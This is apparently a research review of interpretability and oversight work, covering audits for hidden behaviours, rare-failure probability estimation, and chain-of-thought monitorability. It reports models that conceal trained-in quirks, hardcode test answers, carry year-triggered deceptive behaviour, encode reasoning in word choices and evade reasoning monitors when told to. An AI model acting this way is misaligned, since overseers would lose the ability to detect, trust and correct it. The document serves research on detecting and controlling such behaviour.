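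The baseline succeeded 35.5% of the time. Giving the agent prefilling or a similar black-box tool to operate by itself made almost no difference. When a second language model generated many varied inputs for these tools, success rose to 52–58%. White-box tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained with documents and the weaker concealment training, but lowered it by about 3.5 to 4 percentage points on the KTO models.

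The hardest models were those trained on conversations and then with KTO. On these models, the agent did worse with nine of the twelve tools than it did by chatting alone, and the best tool improved its score by only 2.1 points. If Sheshadri and colleagues had built all their models from documents with the weaker concealment training, they would have concluded that white-box tools generally help. Nobody knows which kind of training best resembles the way a future model might come to hide something.

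Because full audits are expensive, Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools on 12 of the models using a quicker test of whether a tool's output contained useful information about the behaviour. This proxy could mislead, because some tools that produced such information did not help the agent. One model, for example, cheats on programming problems by hardcoding the answers to test cases. Sparse autoencoders revealed features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent then asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating.

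Autoencoders did help in one case, when the agent used them to find a bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, up from 1. But with two of the black-box tools that used a second model, it found the bias in 15, so a comparison with the chat baseline alone would have exaggerated the benefit of autoencoders. A stronger agent might make better use of the white-box tools, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the presentation of a tool to matter less as agents improve.

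### How much agreement there is by late 2026

Some results now have support from more than one benchmark. Attribution patching with integrated gradients is a sensible first choice for finding circuits, since it did well on Gupta and colleagues' networks with planted circuits and on most of the ordinary models. Supervised methods are better than autoencoders at locating a variable that researchers can already name. Researchers also have a clearer idea of which controls to include, such as random circuits, whole-activation swaps and an auditor without special tools.

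Researchers agree much less about which autoencoder is best, because the tests meant to settle this are often too noisy. Comparing circuits also remains laborious. *CircuitKIT* (2026) reports that methods are scattered across code repositories with incompatible formats, which makes results hard to reproduce. It also notes that researchers have mostly kept to a few standard tasks because the pairs of inputs needed for the swaps are hard to construct. The paper presents a toolkit meant to solve these problems, so its authors have a reason to emphasise them, but the complaint closely resembles the one in the 2025 call.

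The benchmarks have done more to standardise how methods are compared than to establish what counts as evidence for an explanation. A circuit with a nearly perfect score in Mueller and colleagues' test reproduces the model's preference between two answers on one task. Researchers may still not know what each connection contributes, or whether the same circuit operates when the wording changes.

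## White-box estimation of rare misbehavior: putting a number on what sampling misses

Open Philanthropy wrote that even gradient-based searches may miss a model's worst inputs because there are too many possible inputs to search. It hoped researchers could use the model's internals to estimate how often rare failures happen.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, gave the formal version of the problem that the 2025 call adopted. Take a model *M*, a distribution *D* of inputs that can be specified exactly, and a yes-or-no property *C* of the model's output. The task is to estimate

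Pr[*C*(*M*(*x*)) = 1], with *x* drawn from *D*

when this probability is too small to measure by random sampling with the available computing power.

Suppose the true probability of a bad output is one in a billion and a researcher can do only 65,536 runs. She should expect about 0.00007 bad outputs, so she will almost certainly see none, just as she would if the probability were one in a trillion. With *n* runs and a probability *P*, the typical relative error of her estimate is about 1/√(*nP*). To get it down to 10%, she needs about 100 bad outputs, which would take about 100 billion runs.

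### How rare behaviour becomes common

Users may run a model far more often than its developer did in training and testing. If a model answers a billion requests a day, a one-in-a-billion failure happens about once a day, and some kinds of harm are serious enough that even one case would be unacceptable.

The inputs may also change. People who write jailbreaks look for inputs that are rare in ordinary use. Wu and Hilton consider deceptive alignment a particularly challenging case. A deceptively aligned model uses clues to detect whether it is still in training, and behaves well only if it is. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk on this work, Hilton (2025) gave the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Hardly any test input today would trigger that detection, but in 2032 most inputs might.

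Wu and Hilton suggest testing for this with a distribution wide enough to give every possible deployment input some probability, however small. If a share *w* of the distribution matches the conditions of deployment, then

failure rate in deployment ≤ failure rate on the wide distribution / *w*

For example, if *w* is one in a million and the failure rate on the wide distribution is one in a billion, the model could still fail on one deployment input in a thousand. To show that it fails on at most one in a million, the researcher would need to show a failure rate of at most one in a trillion on the wide distribution. She would also need a definition of catastrophe so strict that the model couldn't meet it by accident on some strange input.

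### Importance sampling

One way to study a rare event is to sample from a different distribution in which it is more common, then correct for the difference. This is importance sampling. If *p*(*x*) is the probability of an input under the original distribution and *q*(*x*) its probability under the new one, then

Pr[bad output] = average over *q* of (*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)) × *B*(*x*)

where *B*(*x*) is 1 if the model's output on *x* is bad and 0 otherwise.

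Suppose an input consists of three words, each drawn at random from the same list of 1,000, and a model misbehaves only on "violet harbour seven". The probability of misbehavior is 1/1,000³, or one in a billion. A researcher who suspects these words makes each one appear in its position half the time, so the whole phrase appears in about one sample out of eight. To correct for this, she counts each appearance as (1/1,000,000,000)/(1/8), or eight billionths. In 1,000 samples she sees the phrase about 125 times, and 125 × 8 billionths / 1,000 gives the correct probability, one billionth. The typical error is about 8%.

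If the model also misbehaves on "copper window nine", the true probability is two in a billion. Her new distribution almost never produces this second phrase, so her estimate will almost always stay at one in a billion. The formula is still correct on average, because the second phrase would get an enormous weight if it were sampled. But importance sampling tends to underestimate when the search has missed some of the bad inputs, and gives zero when it has missed them all.

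Wu and Hilton tested two versions. Both use gradients to find input tokens that raise a target token's logit, the score the model uses to pick its next token. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) adjusts the probabilities at each position separately, so it can miss a model that responds only to combinations of tokens, such as two identical tokens at the end. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) takes a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time and favouring inputs with a high target logit. Its proposed changes come from an algorithm for finding jailbreaks.

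Both versions need the model's weights to compute gradients, so neither is strictly black-box. But they use the internals only to search for inputs, and they count an input only if the model produces the target.

### Activation extrapolation

A researcher can also record activations on ordinary inputs, fit a probability distribution to them, and calculate how much of that distribution lies where the model would produce the bad output. Wu and Hilton call this activation extrapolation. It can give an estimate above zero even if none of the recorded inputs produces the bad output.

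Their baseline, Gaussian Logit Difference, measures how far the target's logit falls short of the highest logit. If the shortfall follows a normal distribution with an average of 12 and a standard deviation of 2 (invented figures), a shortfall of zero is six standard deviations from the average and has a probability of about one in a billion. With a standard deviation of 2.2, the probability would be about 25 times as high, so a small error in the fit can cause a large error in the estimate.

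Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) makes more use of the activations. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on *n* random inputs and record the activation *v* from which the model computes its logits.
2. Rescale the activations with *u* = *A*⁻¹(*v* − *μ*), where *μ* is their average and *AAᵀ* is their covariance matrix. This step, called whitening, makes the entries of *u* uncorrelated and gives them all the same spread.
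3. Find the shortest *u* that would make the model output the target.
4. Split every recorded *u* into a part *a* along that direction and a remainder *b*.
5. Combine each *a* with each *b*, and report the share of the *n*² combinations that would produce the target.

With 65,536 inputs, the method has about 4.3 billion combinations to draw on, so an event with a probability of one in a billion should turn up about four times. The method doesn't have to check every combination, because for a given *b*, the values of *a* that produce the target form a single interval, and the values inside it can be counted quickly using a sorted list.

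Step 5 treats *a* and *b* as independent, but whitening only ensures that they are uncorrelated. Suppose four inputs give the pairs (5, 0), (−5, 0), (0, 5) and (0, −5), and the model outputs the target if *a* + *b* exceeds 8. None of the four inputs produces the target, but one of the 16 ways to combine an *a* with a *b* does (the 5 from the first pair with the 5 from the third), so QLD estimates 1/16. If the network never makes *a* and *b* large on the same input, the true probability is zero, even though they are uncorrelated. If the network tends to make both large together, QLD underestimates the probability.

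QLD also needs both parts to contribute to the output. Wu and Hilton work through the case where *a* and *b* are independent normal variables. If only *a* matters, recombining the parts doesn't help, and estimating the probability of a one-in-a-billion event still takes about a billion samples. If both matter equally, about 32,000 samples are enough. If *b* matters twice as much as *a*, about 100,000 are. Because *b* contains every direction except *a*, step 3 looks for an unusually important direction to use as *a*, which makes the two contributions less unequal.

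### Which method came closest

Wu and Hilton tested their methods on one-, two- and four-layer transformers with 512-dimensional activations and a vocabulary of about 48,000 tokens. They used eight input distributions, including hexadecimal strings, Python tokens ending in a colon, English words, and "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" followed by capitals and punctuation. Apart from a few fixed tokens, they drew each token independently. They developed the methods on four distributions and kept the other four for the final test, where the results were similar.

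To estimate the true probabilities, they ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs from each distribution. They then picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, or all eligible tokens if there were fewer. Each method was limited to roughly 65,536 runs. Plain sampling would almost always have returned zero with that many runs.

They scored the estimates with a version of the Itakura–Saito loss. For a true probability *P* and an estimate *E*, it is

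*P*/*E* − ln(*P*/*E*) − 1

A perfect estimate has a loss of 0, one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4, and one ten times too low has a loss of 6.7. An estimate of zero would make the loss infinite, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's outputs with a fitted formula, *aEᶜ* + *b*, whose three constants they chose using the true probabilities of the other tokens. The table gives the average loss over all eight distributions. Its first row shows the best constant guess, which stands in for plain sampling.

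| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian Logit Difference | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling performed best at every model size. ITGIS was better on the one-layer model and MHIS on the larger ones, probably because a linear approximation describes larger models less well. QLD's lead over the constant guess shrank from 0.80 to 0.46 as the models grew. When Wu and Hilton gave QLD many more samples, it improved but stopped short of importance sampling's performance, so the independence assumption was limiting its accuracy.

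Even the best method was not very accurate, since a loss of 1.48 corresponds to an estimate about 11 times too high or nearly four times too low. The ranking varied between distributions, and QLD beat MHIS on Spanish text at all three model sizes. QLD also needed less compute, because it used the same 65,536 runs for all 256 targets, while the importance sampling methods needed new runs for each target, including backward passes to compute gradients.

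### Why the losing method still attracts funding

Importance sampling fails if nobody can find an input that triggers the behaviour. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit code. Finding an input with a particular hash is computationally infeasible, so importance sampling would estimate the probability as zero. But someone who understands that the hash behaves like a random number can estimate it as 1 in 2²⁵⁶ without finding such an input. Open Philanthropy gave a similar reason for preferring activation extrapolation, saying it might still work when a behaviour is too rare, or its preconditions too complex, for a search to find.

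Wu and Hilton's other reason concerns training. A developer who can estimate the probability of a bad output can train the model to lower the estimate. With importance sampling, this means finding bad inputs and training on them, which is essentially adversarial training. A model trained this way against one search method often remains vulnerable to others. Activation extrapolation doesn't search for inputs, so it could be a new way to reduce rare failures.

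These are arguments about what better methods could do. The models in Wu and Hilton's experiments were small enough for a search to find many of the triggers, which favours importance sampling. A benchmark with triggers that a search can't find would test the argument for activation extrapolation more fairly, but researchers would have to plant those triggers to know the right answers.

### What the call preferred, and a method that fits

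Open Philanthropy therefore listed better activation extrapolation among its nice-to-have criteria, and was particularly interested in using interpretability to achieve it. It suggested working on models that interpretability researchers had already studied, or using what they had learned about how activations are distributed. For instance, if researchers knew that two features never occur together, they could rule out any combinations of the two that QLD creates.

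Open Philanthropy was also interested, though less so, in better importance sampling, to learn the limits of searching. One suggestion was multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. If one input in ten reaches a first threshold, one in ten of those reaches a second, and so on through nine thresholds, the probability of reaching the last is 0.1⁹, or one in a billion. Each step is common enough to measure with a modest sample.

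The call also preferred settings where brute-force sampling can establish the true probability. But even 4.3 billion samples yield only about four occurrences of a one-in-a-billion event. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) calculate that the "true" value for such an event in Wu and Hilton's benchmark has a standard error of about 48%. Estimates for much rarer events can't be checked by brute-force sampling.

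Parulekar and Liu, whose work Coefficient Giving partly funded, applied multilevel splitting to activations. Their method, GA-AMLS, starts with a population of activations and scores each by the target's logit minus the highest competing logit. At each level, it discards the low-scoring activations, copies the rest, and moves the copies in small random steps. It rejects steps that take a copy back below the threshold, and it favours activations typical of the input distribution. The final estimate is the product of the shares that survived each level.

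GA-AMLS models what is typical with a Student-t distribution, which allows for more extreme values than a normal distribution. In tuning tests, using a normal distribution instead typically made the loss about five times as high. Parulekar and Liu acknowledge that the method still treats the whitened coordinates as independent, but other researchers can replace that assumption with a better description of the activations.

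They also replaced the loss. Wu and Hilton's fitted correction needs true probabilities, which nobody would have in a real deployment. The new loss is

*P*^(α−2) × ∫ (*t* − *P*)(*t* + ε)^(−α) d*t*, from *t* = *P* to *t* = *E*

The small constant ε keeps the formula finite when an estimate is zero, and α sets the penalty for underestimates relative to overestimates. At α = 1.5, an estimate ten times too low gets about the same penalty as one ten times too high. At α = 2, underestimates get the larger penalty, and with ε = 0 the formula becomes the Itakura–Saito loss.

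On Wu and Hilton's benchmark, without the correction, importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens. QLD tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. GA-AMLS was closer to the truth on average, but its errors varied more from token to token. With the balanced loss, GA-AMLS beat all the earlier methods on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. With α = 2, QLD beat GA-AMLS because this loss penalizes underestimates more heavily and QLD tended to overestimate.

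Some of importance sampling's original lead may therefore have come from the correction, which replaced its zeros with more sensible values. For a developer deciding whether a model is safe to release, an estimate ten times too high is usually better than one that is too low. But someone who has to investigate every alarm might prefer GA-AMLS.

### Rare answers to ordinary questions

In this benchmark the model always gives the same output for the same input, so all the randomness is in the inputs. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so even a fixed question may get a harmful answer once in a million tries. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance of a harmful answer the question's elicitation probability. They use a small set of test questions to forecast the highest elicitation probability among the many more questions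 users will ask.

The forecast relies on extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. Suppose the worst of 100 test questions has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the worst of 1,000 has one in 100,000. If this probability keeps rising tenfold with every tenfold increase in questions, the worst of a million will get a harmful answer 1% of the time. These figures are invented and smoother than real data, but they show how researchers can use a trend in the tail to predict a problem that never appears in testing.

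Jones and colleagues also forecast the share of questions whose elicitation probability exceeds a given threshold. They used thresholds that fewer than one question in *m* would exceed, where *m* is the number of test questions, and report that the forecasts were effective in all their settings. A log-normal curve moderately underestimated the extreme values but vastly underestimated how often questions would exceed the threshold. Their own method, which fits only the tail, did much better.

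This approach doesn't need to explain the model's internals, and it uses real answers instead of single tokens. But it extends a pattern from one set of questions to a larger set of the same kind, so the trend may no longer hold if users start asking different kinds of questions, as in the 2032 example.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use a white-box technique to improve importance sampling for a fixed question. They steer the model's activations to create an unsafe version, sample whole answers from it, and reweight those answers to estimate how often the original model would give a harmful answer. According to Parulekar and Liu, this needs substantially fewer samples than sampling from the original model directly.

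The weights become a problem in long answers because each token multiplies the weight by another ratio. If the original model is 0.8 times as likely as the steered one to produce each token, the weight after 100 tokens is 0.8¹⁰⁰, or about two in ten billion. In real answers the ratio varies, so a few answers can dominate the estimate. In some versions, Angell and colleagues therefore let the steered model write only the beginning of the answer, then switch to the original. If they switched after five tokens in this example, the weight would stay at 0.33 for the rest of the answer.

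### Estimates without sampling

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Wu and Hilton did their work, has since made beating random sampling its central research goal. *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates this goal with a detector that calls an output catastrophic only if three conditions hold. If each has a probability of one in a million and they are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring this by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knows the three conditions and that they are independent can estimate each probability separately, with about three million runs in total.

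ARC conjectures that a comparable shortcut exists for every network. Its "matching sampling principle" is roughly that an estimator given a short explanation of a network's structure can be as accurate as sampling for any given running time. In the time that 1/ε² runs of the network would take, the estimator's squared error should be at most ε² times the variance of the output. The full version requires good estimates on average over many randomly chosen questions about the network, so that the explanation can't simply contain the answer.

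The estimator also has to deduce its answer from the structure of the network. If it checks 100 inputs and finds an output of 1 each time, it may count those 100, but it must not assume that other inputs behave the same way unless it has an explanation for the pattern. The explanation could be as large as the network and unreadable to humans, since only an algorithm has to use it.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) proves a result of this kind for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks without attention, with random weights. The method calculates how each layer changes the distribution of activations. For example, if a neuron's input follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, its output after a ReLU has mean 0.40 and variance 0.34, and a formula gives both numbers without running the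 network. The method also tracks how neurons vary together, using statistics called cumulants. First- and second-order cumulants are means and covariances, and higher-order ones measure departures from a normal distribution.

For a fixed number of layers and a large enough width *n*, the method reaches a small target error ε in time proportional to *n*/ε², compared with *n*²/ε² for sampling. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLU. On networks 256 neurons wide with two hidden layers, the method's error was about 1,000 times lower than sampling's. With four hidden layers, it was about 10 to 100 times lower. With eight, the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling.

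In a test of rare events, the researchers estimated how often an output exceeds a high threshold. Using about as much computation as 5,695 runs, their estimates had a relative error below 30% for probabilities down to about one in 570,000. Sampling with the same budget would usually have found no events that rare.

These results show that calculation can beat sampling by a wide margin, but only for random networks. Training adds structure that the method doesn't account for, and Wu, Lecomte and colleagues expect that an estimator for trained networks would need information about how training proceeded. In 2025 ARC reported substantial progress on wide two-layer networks in which only the second layer was trained. But it failed to explain a 432-parameter network in AlgZoo, which suggests how difficult fully trained networks may be.

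### From one token to an agent's actions

The events that worry safety researchers, such as an agent sabotaging its developer's code, are very different from these benchmarks. A developer worried about a single token could block it, but an agent's sabotage may take hundreds of steps that each look harmless.

Wu and Hilton point out that a formal property can be more complex than a token. One could define "writes buggy code" by asking a second model, the judge, whether the code contains a bug. This makes the problem well defined but much harder to solve. QLD works because the activations that produce a given token form a simple region in the last layer. No such region is known for buggy code, since each token affects the ones after it and the judge is itself a complicated network. ARC adds that a model smarter than the judge might learn to fool it.

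Another problem is that the benchmark's inputs are words in random order, whereas real prompts have grammar and context. Wu and Hilton suggest using a second model to generate realistic inputs. An agent's inputs also include websites, files and other people's replies, which depend on what the agent has already done. Nobody can specify the distribution of these inputs exactly, and an estimate for a simplified distribution could be badly wrong for the real one.

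Checking an estimate would also be impractical. Even if one run of an agent cost only a cent, far less than a long task would cost, the 100 billion runs needed to measure a one-in-a-billion failure would cost $1 billion. Researchers would have to test a method on more common failures and trust it on rarer ones. Parulekar and Liu warn that nobody has yet tested whether their results hold for models of modern size. They also note that an activation their method finds may not correspond to any text a user could write, so they recommend treating its estimates as diagnostic evidence rather than a guarantee.

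*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes the long-term plan of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which is to build an estimator for how often a model will cause a catastrophe, then train the model until the estimate is acceptably small. But training might lower the estimate without lowering the risk. With QLD, for example, a model could learn to make *a* and *b* large only on the same rare inputs, and the independence assumption would then make the failure look much rarer than it is. ARC therefore wants an estimator that stays accurate when a model has been optimised against it, but no method tested on language models has yet been shown to do this.

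## Externalized reasoning and transparent architectures: building models that are easier to read

Most of the call's interpretability areas concern language models as developers already build them. In two areas, Open Philanthropy asked for new models that are easier to understand. Applicants could train a model to do more of its reasoning in written text or simplify the network itself.

### Weak in one pass, strong with a long chain

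A model's chain of thought can be accurate and still leave out much of its reasoning, because the model also computes in every forward pass. Open Philanthropy saw some hope in reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1, which did well with far fewer parameters than more conventional models. This suggested that some of their abilities had moved from the forward pass into the chain of thought. A smaller network also has less capacity for undetectable planning.

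Researchers had already proved that a chain of thought extends the class of problems a language model can solve. In experiments, models reliably combined several facts, for example to name the birthplace of a film's director, only when they wrote out the steps. A model might need to combine facts within a single forward pass to scheme without leaving any text behind.

Applicants therefore had to develop a training method that leaves a model very weak over a single forward pass but much stronger with a long chain of thought in natural language, as measured by benchmark performance per token generated. Because companies already profit from reasoning models, the method had to widen the gap between performance with and without a chain of thought more than existing techniques do. Applicants could compare their method with a model that already reasons at length, such as R1, or do basic research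 on weaker models. In their budget, they had to state how much computing power they needed to learn whether the method works at all, and how much to learn whether it can compete.

One suggested project was to have a frontier model add reasoning to a training dataset before each word that is hard to predict, until every word follows easily from the text before it. An extremely small model trained on this data might reason well in writing but be incoherent when it can't write its reasoning down. Another suggested project was to filter the training data so that a model could reason about scheming only in writing.

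### What the gap can and can't show

To measure the gap, a researcher gives each model the same 1,000 maths problems twice. The first time, the model must answer immediately with a number. The second time, it may write up to 2,000 tokens before answering. The table compares an existing reasoning model with three new ones, and all its figures are invented.

| Test | Existing model | New model, readable | New model, filler | New model, coded |
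|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 40% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Answer after a chain of thought | 80% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Gap | 40 points | 65 points | 65 points | 65 points |
| Chain replaced with dots | 41% | 11% | 74% | 11% |
| Chain paraphrased | 79% | 74% | 74% | 14% |

All three new models have the same wide gap, but only the readable one depends on what its chain of thought means. The filler model does just as well with a row of dots, because it uses the extra tokens as space for computation and its words carry no information about the answer. The coded model needs its exact wording, because it stores intermediate results in word choices that look meaningless to a reader. Open Philanthropy gave the example of a model that stores a result by choosing whether to start with "Sure" or "Alright". It called this encoded reasoning and listed it as a separate research area in the call.

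A wide gap is evidence against another kind of unfaithfulness, in which the model chooses an answer first and then writes a justification. A model that can't answer a question immediately can't have worked out the answer before it starts writing. But this doesn't apply to questions the model can answer without reasoning.

The gap can also be misleading if training has only taught the model to give bad immediate answers. The researcher can check by briefly fine-tuning the model to answer directly. If its score returns to 40%, the ability was in the forward pass all along.

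A model's reasoning can be readable and still leave out something that influenced its answer. The Brazilian magazine Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic gave models hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of cases and R1 in 39%. Zaman and Srivastava later showed that a hint can shape the written steps without being explicitly mentioned. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test were faithful by other measures.

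### How readable chains of thought were in late 2026

In July 2025, researchers from several leading AI companies and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a position paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak et al., 2025). It describes reading models' reasoning for signs of intended misbehaviour as a new but fragile opportunity.

OpenAI relied heavily on chain-of-thought monitoring. Pachocki's *An Alien Mind* (2026) explains that the company rewarded models for results and tried not to supervise their reasoning, so that training would give them no direct incentive to hide anything in it. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reported that monitoring the chain of thought could be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*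 reported that models could rarely shape their reasoning on request, which the company found reassuring.

Six months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, reported that monitorability had decreased relative to the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI measured this with tests from *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues. In these tests, a second model, the monitor, reads the chain of thought and answers a question about what the first model did, such as whether it used a hint or tried to cheat. The score is the share of real cases that the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases that it clears. A monitor that catches 90% and clears 80% scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero.

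Astra scored lower than Sol at most reasoning lengths. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes this mainly to Astra writing shorter chains of thought and more often leaving them empty or nearly empty. In several tests, the difference largely disappeared when OpenAI compared longer chains of equal length. It remained in two tests because Astra justified an answer that the researchers had influenced as if it had reached that answer independently.

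The system card also reports large changes in what Astra can do without revealing its reasoning:

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Length of maths problem solved half the time without a chain of thought | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens that follow an instruction about their style or content | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Deliberate wrong answers that a chain-of-thought monitor catches when the model has orders to hide them | Nearly 100% | Under 11% |

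AISI measured the problem lengths and warned that Astra's figure may be too high if similar problems were in its training data. If the figure is right, Astra is much stronger in a single forward pass, the opposite of what Open Philanthropy wanted. The gap between its performance with and without a chain of thought may not have narrowed, because Astra could also have improved with one. But monitoring gets harder as a model can do more without writing out its reasoning, even if that gap stays wide.

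Some of the evidence is more encouraging. OpenAI asked Astra to secretly solve maths problems while it worked on a coding task. Astra can't solve these problems without a chain of thought, and a monitor that could see its reasoning and actions always noticed what it was doing. OpenAI concludes that Astra probably can't hide complex reasoning inside ordinary text, so the danger may be largely limited to misbehaviour that needs little reasoning. The worst results also come from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. But in one test, just telling Astra that a monitor was reading its chain of thought made it write much less, and it carried out some successful attacks without writing any reasoning.

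A full chain of thought can also make a monitor miss more violations. Exame reports an AISI simulation in which a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, checked records of violations by GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19% of them when it was given only the actions and 51% when it was also given the reasoning. OpenAI did not publish the number of records or explain the result. In other researchers' tests, the reasoning helped monitors find problems. The monitor in this simulation may have classified bad actions as harmless because the reasoning included plausible explanations for them.

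### Why reasoning moved back inside

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gives three reasons for the decline. Models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that developers have to supervise, they have become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and better pretraining has made them much more capable without written reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) supports much of this. It found that models which predict text better can do more without a chain of thought, and that reinforcement learning and model-generated training data can increase models' control over their chains of thought. The researchers call both capability without a chain of thought and control over it imperfect proxies for monitorability, but they expect monitoring to become harder as models improve. The business magazine Inc. Russia reports that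 in some of the study's tests, models with more control were no better at evading monitors.

Architecture also affects how readable a model's reasoning is. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) says that part of Astra uses recurrent depth, which means running the same layers repeatedly. This saves computing power but lets more of the reasoning happen without text. OpenAI is quite confident that the architecture did not cause Astra's greater control over its chain of thought. This does not establish how much the architecture contributed to Astra's ability to work without a chain of thought, and OpenAI later found that some architectural changes do increase that ability.

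In an ordinary transformer, information from the last layers can return to the first only through the text, so long reasoning has to pass through words. A forum post, *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth*, argues that some recurrent designs remove this limit. If early computation on a new token can read what deeper computation stored for previous tokens, the model could reason through that stored information while writing meaningless filler. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a measure, which companies could publish, of how much step-by-step thinking a design allows without text.

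By December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) had reported that several of the properties that make systems monitorable were weakening. It therefore seems much less likely than it did in early 2025 that reasoning models will naturally become easier to inspect. But the approach that Open Philanthropy wanted to fund may still work. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI has found that a smaller model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a stronger model with a short one and is easier to monitor. The smaller model also needs more computing power when used this way, so companies have a financial reason not to do it. The requirement to go beyond commercial research is therefore more important now than when the call opened.

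### What counts as a more transparent network

For transparent architectures, Open Philanthropy allowed early work on toy models but required applicants to eventually build a language model at least as capable as Pythia-70m, the smallest of the Pythia models used in the study of random networks. Without such a model, it would be hard to know whether a design helps with language models. Applicants had to state their budget in the same two parts as for externalized reasoning and investigate whether the new model was more interpretable than existing ones. Open Philanthropy also preferred that they analyse how much harder it would be to reach frontier capabilities with the new design.

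Researchers could stay close to the standard transformer, making their findings more likely to transfer, or depart further from it to make the network much clearer. Suggestions included designs without superposition and a training term that pushes computation into the earliest possible layers, leaving only complex circuits in the later ones.

Open Philanthropy warned that converting a component into natural language or a boolean circuit (a network of simple logical operations) is not significant progress by itself. For example, someone could describe a layer's million weights in sentences like "multiply the first number by 0.6, then add 0.8 times the fourth." Each sentence would be clear, but nobody would understand the layer any better.

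Open Philanthropy marked this area with a dagger because it had doubts about the area's tractability and about its own expertise. These doubts also affected its suggestions. One was to replace a model's early layers with questions about the prompt, which another language model would answer. Open Philanthropy thought this was probably too expensive in its current form and wanted only proposals that solved that problem.

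### Weight-sparse transformers

The best-known attempt since the call is *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025). The OpenAI researchers trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to zero by keeping only the largest ones in each matrix after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections to trace.

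For small changes to an architecture, Open Philanthropy suggested running an established technique on both the new model and a conventional one. Gao and colleagues used a new technique, but their comparison follows the same logic:

1. They choose a sparse model and a dense one that predict Python equally well. Otherwise, the sparse model's circuits might be smaller only because it does less.
2. They give both models 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark.
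3. For each task, an algorithm learns which nodes to keep. It fixes the others at their average activation and looks for the smallest circuit that still reaches a set level of performance.
4. They count the connections in each circuit and average the counts over the tasks.

The sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller. Removing a circuit's few nodes from the full model severely damaged performance on the task, so those nodes were necessary for it.

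The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another records which kind it is, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the string. In another task, Gao and colleagues found that a model estimates how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the whole text. They predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets, and it did. Long lists caused the same error in dense models of similar ability, so the finding applied beyond the sparse model.

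However, the researchers chose the three tasks they interpreted by hand because the tasks seemed simple, and each circuit took about a day of work. Some nodes in the more complex circuits still took part in several computations.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines whether even single weights have understandable roles. It applies the same procedure to one of Gao and colleagues' models, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70m. In the sparse models, a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights could be explained individually, far more than in the dense ones. The two models trained on stories are the more useful comparison, because Pythia-70m also differs from the sparse models in its training data.

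Whether sparsity makes a model's circuits simpler can depend on whether one counts nodes or connections. In *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026), researchers removed weights from vision transformers after training. In DeiT-B, removing the smallest 70% of the weights increased the share of nodes in its circuits by 3.75 percentage points, yet the circuits of the pruned versions contained 3.1 to 8.7 times fewer weights than those of the original. Gao and colleagues count connections, which favours sparse models, although their models could also reorganise during training. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) makes a similar point about measurement, using models of about 416 million parameters trained to suggest steps in formal proofs.

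The larger obstacle is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of comparable ability. Enlarging a sparse model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed made it both more capable and easier to interpret, but Gao and colleagues struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to approach the efficiency of dense ones, which supports Open Philanthropy's doubts about tractability.

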